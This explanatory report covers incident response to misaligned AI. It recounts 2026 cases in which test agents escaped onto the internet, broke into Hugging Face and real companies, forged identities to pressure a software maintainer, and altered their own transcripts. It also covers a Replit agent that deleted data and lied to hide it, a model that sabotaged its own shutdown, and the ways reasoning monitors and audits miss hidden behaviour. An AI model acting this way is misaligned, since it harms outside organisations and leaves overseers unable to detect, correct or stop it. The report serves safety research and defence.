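# Limiting the damage after a misaligned AI system is deployed, and how much research it deserves

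## What does it mean to limit damage after a misaligned system is deployed?

A misaligned AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Most research on the problem tries to prevent it by training systems to behave as intended and testing each new one for misalignment before anybody relies on it. Damage limitation is the work that remains if prevention fails and a misaligned system is already in use. Someone then has to notice the problem, stop the system, remove whatever it left behind and restore normal operation. People who defend computer networks have done similar work for decades under the name of incident response, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

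### Misalignment and deployment

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to shape, gives an example of misalignment. Although nobody intended it to, an early version of a well-known chatbot occasionally threatened its users, and told one of them that it could blackmail, hack and ruin them.

Such things happen because developers train a model by adjusting it until its outputs score well on some measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A model can score well without doing what they wanted. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were right, without improving the answers. In another experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot of a game level. When they moved the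 coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Some faults have nothing to do with a system's aims. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, distinguishes misalignment from "pure malfunction" in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). In a pure malfunction, a system stops working as intended, as when a model returns gibberish because its server has run out of memory. Whoever is on call may not know at first which kind of fault they are dealing with, but the first few steps are much the same for both.

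Deployment means putting a model to real use, as when a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers. A developer also deploys a model when its own engineers let an unreleased version write and run the code for their next experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list automated research, important business processes and the handling of sensitive company data among such internal uses, and note that outsiders see much less of these than of external uses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Apollo's researchers, had already pointed out that the internal version may run with different safeguards and permissions from the one customers get. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for about six months before the public did. A misaligned system could therefore do its damage before anyone outside the company knew it existed.

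### The stages of incident response

The classic account of the stages comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose 2012 guide to computer security incidents has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that guide with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*. They explain that incidents were once rare and over in a day or two, but now happen often and can take weeks or months to clear up. They rearranged the phases but kept all the work, and they tell organisations to assume that another incident is inevitable.

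Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argues in a talk abstract published by NIST (2026) that every phase of incident response needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model or an autonomous agent. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) is one detailed attempt to do this. Suppose a software company maintains its code with an AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as editing files and running programs. In training, the agent learned to switch off any test that its changes fail and then report the job as done.

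Preparation is what the company does before it knows about any of this. It keeps a list of the models it runs and the data, prompts and tools each one depends on. It stores backup copies and practises restoring them. It also decides who may switch a model off. In the Coalition's sample division of duties, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the lawyers are consulted. Our company would also want to know how to maintain its code for a week without the agent.

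The next steps are detection and analysis, in which somebody notices that something is wrong, then works out what happened and how far it reached. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually feed in the same input, get the same error and trace it to its source. But a model may give a harmful answer today and a harmless one tomorrow to the same prompt, as Microsoft staff point out on the company's security blog, and there is no single faulty line of code to find. Investigators therefore depend on records. The Coalition wants companies to keep the prompts, the raw outputs, the model version and a log of every tool the agent used, since they may not be able to regenerate them later. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that operators often cannot observe why an AI system made a decision, and that if they cannot tell how far an incident extends, they may shut down far more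 than they need to.

Containment stops the incident from spreading, often before anyone understands it. The company can withdraw the agent's permission to edit files, cut its network access, wipe the memory it carries between sessions, or replace the model with an earlier version, which engineers call a rollback. Ideally it first copies the logs and the model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), because containment can destroy evidence. NIST's 2012 guide warns that a compromised machine may run a program that regularly checks its connection to another machine and wipes the disk if responders disconnect the network. Disconnecting an agent might similarly not be enough, since jobs it had scheduled on other machines could keep running.

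Removal, which NIST calls eradication, means making sure that no working copy or hidden effect of the system remains. For a virus, this mostly means deleting files and closing stolen accounts. For the agent, engineers have to find what it left behind, such as disabled tests, altered files, or passwords it saved. They also have to remove the misaligned behavior itself, which they can't delete like a virus's files because training has spread it through the weights. They can go back to a version from before the behavior appeared, if they have one, or they can retrain. Then they try to provoke the behavior again. Outputs vary from run to run, so a hundred clean runs make it less likely that the behavior has survived, but this is weaker than the proof a programmer gets from fixing a bug.

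During recovery, the company restores its services and data, along with people's trust in them. The Coalition recommends bringing a model back in phases, with safety tests before it goes live and closer monitoring afterwards. NIST's guide sorts incidents by recovery effort, from those where existing staff can predict the time required to those it labels "not recoverable", such as the theft and publication of sensitive data. Our company's incident probably falls between these. It can replace the agent in an afternoon, but it may have to recheck months of code that went through while the tests were off.

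The last stage is review, which NIST called one of the most important parts of incident response and the one that teams most often leave out. NIST suggests a meeting within several days to discuss what happened, how well people dealt with it and what they needed to know sooner. When the incident involves a model, the Coalition also proposes using the incident records in later rounds of training.

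### Why misuse is a different problem

People can also do harm with a model that works as its developer intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse and misalignment as separate categories of risk, and Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use from malfunctions, where they discuss loss of control. The tools for limiting damage from misuse and misalignment overlap a good deal, since a developer who can restrict or withdraw a model can do so for either reason. In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote a single response plan for both.

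When someone misuses a model, the developer can close that person's account, perhaps call the police, and leave the model running for everyone else. Closing accounts does not help with a misaligned model, because the fault is in the model itself and every copy has it.

Misalignment is also harder to detect with the usual tools. Nelson and colleagues define an incident partly as harm done "without lawful authority", and all their examples involve an attacker. The agent that switched off the tests used permissions the company had given it, so an alarm built to catch intruders might never have gone off. Part of the evidence also came from the agent itself, which had reported that the work was done. Retesting the agent afterwards may mislead too, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use.

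It can be hard to tell from a single case whether the problem comes from the model's training or from an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI's example of a "rogue" agent is an assistant that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The model may have picked up an odd association in training, or an attacker may have planted instructions in a document the assistant read, which is known as indirect prompt injection. Retraining might fix the first problem, but it would leave the planted text in place, and the assistant might well close the curtain again.

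### Prevention, response and resilience

Prevention is the effort to avoid training or deploying a misaligned system. A developer might test a new model for deceptive answers and hold back the release if it finds any. Response begins once such a system is in use, as when the software company revokes its agent's permissions and restores last month's version. Resilience is the ability of an organisation or society to absorb a failure and keep working. A hospital with enough trained staff to schedule operations by hand can lose its AI scheduler for a week and keep running.

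Response depends on somebody noticing the failure, while resilience depends on this less, if at all. The hospital's staff are useful whether the scheduler is misaligned, hacked or offline, but somebody has to pay them even in years when nothing goes wrong. Response and resilience also help each other. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) expects officials to order a drastic shutdown more readily if they know the country can cope with it.

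Limiting damage overlaps with prevention. Bengio and colleagues define resilience as the ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" shocks, and under "resist" they include measures that make a shock less likely, which many people would call prevention. The review stage of incident response also exists largely to prevent the next incident. Anyone counting how much work goes into each category has to decide how to classify such measures.

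### The claim, and where it came from

Gruetzemacher, who works at Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, wrote in May 2026 that the current literature "focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention" and that "very little addresses what to do" once an AI system is running beyond human control. He wants research and planning specifically for such incidents.

He writes about the extreme end of the problem. He uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. The threatening chatbot falls far short of this definition. Apollo Research uses the term more broadly. Its categories run from "deviation", which causes some harm or inconvenience, through "bounded" loss of control, which people can still contain at great cost, to "strict" loss of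 control, which ends in human extinction.

Loss of control can happen without a misaligned system. Gruetzemacher includes accidents in which many AI agents interact faster than people can supervise them, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it. A shortage of papers on loss of control would therefore be weak evidence of how well companies can handle a code agent with a bad habit.

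O'Brien and colleagues, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had already made this complaint in September 2023, when they found "very little public work" on what to do about a model after its deployment. They called the attention to prevention warranted, because good safety engineers design hazards out before they plan for accidents, but they asked for contingency plans as well. Their plans covered only models whose developer still controls access. They left out open-weight models, whose trained weights the developer has published, because anyone can run a copy and restrictions are largely unenforceable.

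Others then looked at the government's role. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security, with loss of control as one of its three scenarios. In February 2025 the Chinese government added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A number of reports that year focused on loss of control. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published several of them, including *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), and Apollo's playbook followed in November.

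Gruetzemacher cites most of this work and says that the most relevant of it had appeared within the past year. He also asks for more than O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted a second layer behind prevention. He argues that resilience offers politically tractable ways to reduce existential risk, and that neither alignment research nor proposals to pause AI development can offer these.

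## What happened when AI systems broke into outside organisations in 2026?

Two months after Gruetzemacher's paper appeared, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. OpenAI had not asked them to. It was running them through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and they looked outside the test for a way to cheat. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three break-ins it had not known about. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught agents targeting strangers during one of its tests. Meta has also reported that its models hacked real systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

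The organisations involved were testing these models and had not deployed them for this work. But the agents did things on other people's computers that nobody intended, and somebody had to notice, stop them and clean up.

### A timeline of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
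| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging notes with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server, and rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents are soon back on the internet |
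| 11 July | Agents begin to break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off network access, and the agents' recorded actions end |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A second break-in, at OpenAI itself, sets off an alert there |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI acknowledges its role in public |
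| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts earlier, at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, because it includes the time the agents spent setting up on other companies' services. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions between then and the afternoon of 13 July.

### Early warnings and a failed clean-up

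OpenAI had several chances to act before the break-in. What its internal team saw in late May did not get through to the people who needed to know. On 27 June, responders traced the suspicious activity to its source, including the agents' improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered.

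On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server they were using to exchange messages. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had created an administrator account and installed their own programs. This time the response was much closer to what the incident guides recommend. OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version into service. It restarted the tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached the public internet, and by that afternoon the agents had a new message board.

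The responders had cleaned up a server, but OpenAI restarted the tests with the same model, so the thousands of new agents had the same tendencies as the earlier ones. OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when a message board and unauthorised internet access were available, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left on the rebuilt server, and used them to regain administrator access.

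### How Hugging Face found the intrusion

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems early on Saturday 11 July. They ran their first command there that afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from one small foothold to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze of a longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion was detected through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and group related ones. That must have happened by Monday 13 July, since the agents' last recorded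 action came at 14:14 UTC that day, after the security team had cut network access. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* cites Hugging Face as saying that the agents were inside for about three days before detection, while OpenAI's timestamps suggest slightly less than two and a half.

Hugging Face then closed the security holes the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, began replacing its passwords and keys, and reported the matter to law enforcement. It also changed its alerting so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

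Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the log of the agents' actions. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need one.

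### Working out whose agents they were

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model it was or whose. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any of OpenAI's data.

The alert of 19 July was about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI, and at first nothing linked it to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in to its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server and the same storage account.

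Establishing who was responsible required evidence from both companies and took nine days from the start of the break-in, or four from Hugging Face's announcement. In a different case that delay might have been dangerous, because a government attacked by an unknown AI system may have to decide what to do before anyone can tell it whether the attack was deliberate. Schneier, who writes about computer security, thinks the incident would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

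### Stopping the agents and shutting down the model

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and gained root access (full control) on a machine in its cloud infrastructure. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and at first cut off all outgoing network access for research jobs of this kind.

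Shutting down the model took much longer. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped. On 25 July the company ended training and use of the main model involved and of others derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. OpenAI seems not to have had a complete list of where its models were running, although such a list is among the first things the Coalition for Secure AI tells companies to prepare.

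### What the agents damaged

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, and OpenAI had invited them to investigate. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud services and internal messaging. They also got into accounts on other companies' services, four in all, according to Forlini.

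The harm to the public was small. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face reports that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. The clean-up was most of the burden, and if Mexico Business News is right, Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

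### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it said that they "should" have done so.

OpenAI is adding a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The procedure will define which behaviours staff must escalate, how severe each one is, which teams must respond, and who can pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building tools to halt whole classes of tests at once, and to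 end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. Meanwhile, it paused some training.

The 30-minute rule looks like the most useful of these changes. OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, and its staff investigated, understood roughly what the agents were doing and let them continue. Better detection would not have helped much, but a rule that makes stopping the default might have, if someone had classed the alert as severe.

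OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the monitoring would have done, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, after learning from this incident what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim; OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were outside the scope of their work.

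### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts that day, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs, the earliest of them from April.

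In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour. One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further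 into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned around 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on Monday 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to contact the third.

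Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude had false information about its surroundings. That fits much of what happened, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking after it had recognised that a company was real. The classification hardly matters for the response. The transcripts had been available since April, and Anthropic accepts that reviewing them more thoroughly, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

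### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a single cybersecurity challenge, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one. AISI used Mythos 5 in 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so they did not escape containment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

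In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond what the test allowed, and AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the change. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

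The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it says that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being vigilant.

This all happened between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It then worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to delete what the agent had left there and warn the users it had contacted. The deletion was useful because one agent had posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them.

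The first of these actions came four days after OpenAI's public admission and two days after Anthropic stopped its own tests. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

### Who noticed, and how much that proves

In all three cases the organisation running the test found out late. OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents first got into Hugging Face, AISI took up to three days to find out, and Anthropic took about three months. Only AISI discovered the problem entirely by itself. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and Anthropic started looking because of what a competitor had published.

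None of the organisations running the tests caught the break-ins by watching the tests. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to these runs. AISI had nothing designed to monitor a test in progress. At both, the alarm came from ordinary network security tools that companies use against human intruders. These tools reacted because the agents were behaving like intruders, so they probably would not have detected the code agent that switched off its own tests.

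Once people looked, they stopped the agents quickly. AISI took an hour, and Anthropic halted its tests on the day it began its review. This is encouraging, but the clean-up of 5 and 6 July was also quick, and its effect lasted less than two days. At Hugging Face, containment was only partly responsible for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July. Activity against Hugging Face had dropped substantially before the company cut them off.

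The agents were also easy opponents in some ways. They ran on computers that the testers controlled and could turn off. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to fool the automatic scorer, but saw little evidence that they tried to get around human reviewers. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. A system that tried to cause damage or avoid being switched off would have been much harder for the responders to handle.

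However, all three organisations had turned off or reduced the safeguards that protect the public versions of these models. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic says that its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. The rates found in these tests also don't show how often such incidents would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, but it used one difficult challenge with the internet open, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible.

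Every investigation relied on transcripts that the testers had kept of their own runs, and even these may not be fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues report that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the transcript show a different command from the one it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues published before seeing OpenAI's report, and neither report explains the difference.

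## How would anyone find out that a system in use is misaligned?

A misaligned system that stays within its permissions will not set off the kind of network alarm that exposed the agents at OpenAI and AISI. Somebody has to notice the problem in what the system does or writes, learn of it from a complaint, or find it by retesting the model.

### Automated monitoring

No large developer has enough staff to review everything its models do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to reconstruct how a leading AI company might monitor the coding agents its own engineers use. In this reconstruction, software logs the agents' work and flags suspicious sessions. Filters then discard some of these and summarise others, and people examine a minority in depth.

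This kind of monitoring can pick up actions, such as commands, file changes and network connections, but these often don't show why the agent acted. An agent that deletes a test may be cheating, or it may be removing a test that nobody needs. The reason sometimes appears in the model's chain of thought, the text that many models write while working through a problem. *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper from OpenAI, reported that a model's reasoning commonly spelled out how it would subvert a task. In the same study, another model, GPT-4o, was very effective at detecting reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task), even with only simple instructions.

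Carlucci and colleagues point to several gaps in oversight. The monitoring they reconstruct can lag about 30 minutes behind the agents, which can do a lot in that time. Reviewers may not keep up with all the code that agents change, and some categories of code are not monitored at all.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out, as Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains. Leaving out enough to fool a monitor seems harder. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), cites work by Emmons and colleagues in which models needed detailed strategies or repeated optimisation to do it.

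This may not last. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the test for it did not exist yet. Some models may also do part of their reasoning outside the text, where a monitor that reads text would miss it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra would use one such technique, called "recurrent depth".

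### What happened when training penalised written reasoning

Developers can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while the features of a solution that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

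Cheng, who quotes this part of the report, also describes Google's comparison with a similar run in which the model's reasoning was not exposed to the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline in the other one.

Anyone who counted suspicious phrases would have thought the model was improving a great deal, although its behaviour had become somewhat worse. At the end of the run the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained useful. But a developer who still assumed that it mentioned almost 90% would have badly underestimated the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

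### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harm is rare. Suppose a model handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and does something harmful in 10 of them. The company's monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and misses one harmful session.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes a person ten minutes to check, the company needs about 170 hours of checking a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. They would spend nearly all their time on false alarms and might well become careless.

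The company could use a second, slower monitor to check the first one's alarms. If the second monitor passes on 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, staff would see about 8 true alarms and 50 false ones. That is far more manageable, but the company would miss about two harmful sessions a day instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both are language models with similar training.

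Frequent misbehaviour is much easier to find. If a new version of the model misbehaved in 1,000 sessions a day instead of 10, the first monitor would raise about 900 true alarms alongside the 1,000 false ones, and staff would probably recognise the pattern after checking a handful of them. The difficult case is a model that rarely misbehaves but does serious damage when it does.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends sorting alarms by severity and by how many people or systems the problem could affect. Sorting matters even more for a company with a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute rule, which makes pausing the default. With 1,000 false alarms a day, the company would be pausing something almost constantly, so it can apply the rule only to a small number of severe alerts.

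### Reports from users and staff

The Coalition also tells companies to set up channels for complaints from users, reports from staff and alerts from suppliers. Users sometimes notice harm that nobody designed a monitor to find. In 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database while under explicit instructions to change nothing. Users were almost certain to notice eventually, because their data was gone. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the agent then created over 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. It also falsely claimed that a rollback was impossible, which delayed the recovery.

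Users are much less likely to report behaviour they enjoy or cannot check. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that learns to agree with everyone because agreement earned high ratings in training. Its users might keep giving it high ratings while it confirmed their mistakes. They also cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which models learned from user feedback to manipulate people. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Most users would have had nothing to report, and those who were manipulated might not have noticed.

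Staff can see internal versions of a model and raw logs that users never see. Their reports are only useful if they reach somebody who can act on them. What OpenAI's internal team saw in late May did not reach anyone who could. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents they studied describe incident reporting without naming who carries it out. They add that companies may have someone in this role without disclosing it.

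### Outside researchers and incident databases

Researchers outside a company can try experiments that its own staff did not think of. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let their computer environment shut down in the middle of a task. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Telling the models more clearly that shutdown took priority reduced the sabotage, but some models still sabotaged the mechanism.

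Outsiders can usually test only the versions a company has released, and they cannot look through its customers' sessions. So they can show that a model will do something in a particular set-up, but they have more trouble showing how often it does so in ordinary use. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) similarly argues that alignment in practice depends partly on how people interact with a system and where they use it, and that existing benchmarks measure too little of this.

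Shared databases help companies notice patterns that none of them could see alone. The public AI Incident Database lists the Replit case as incident 1152. A company that hears of one case may treat it as a fluke, but would probably look more closely after reading about several from different developers. Even a single public report can help, as when OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find its own break-ins.

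But a database contains only what somebody noticed and chose to report. A rise in entries may mean that systems are behaving worse, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested. A short public entry is also unlikely to include the logs an investigator would need to work out the cause.

### Searching a model for hidden aims

In an alignment audit, investigators look for aims or habits that a model does not reveal when asked. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people could do this. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would rate highly, including things the graders rated highly by mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found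 the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

That experiment tested only one model, and human teams are slow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with an AI agent as the investigator. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

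The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for each combination of target and tools.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
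|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that makes the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

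The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It helped only a little on models that had learned from demonstrations, and the benefit largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger training against confession. Tools that examine or alter a model's internals raised the average success rate on the easiest targets from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference on the models trained on demonstrations.

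More evidence did not always lead to more success. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool, overlooked the relevant output, or saw it but did not draw the right conclusion.

These success rates are too generous in one respect, because the investigator knew a behaviour had been planted and could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A company auditing its own model does not know whether there is anything to find, and nine wrong guesses would waste a lot of its time. On the other hand, a stronger investigator with more time would probably have done better, and none of the tools gave access to the training data, which the successful teams had in 2025. But even with the best tool, the investigator failed in about two-fifths of attempts, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

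*ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Anthropic used automated auditors to test Claude Opus 4 before its release. Petri, which many researchers use for automated auditing, has one model invent a scenario and play it out with the model under test. But invented scenarios can look artificial. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models behaved better when they recognised that they were in a test.

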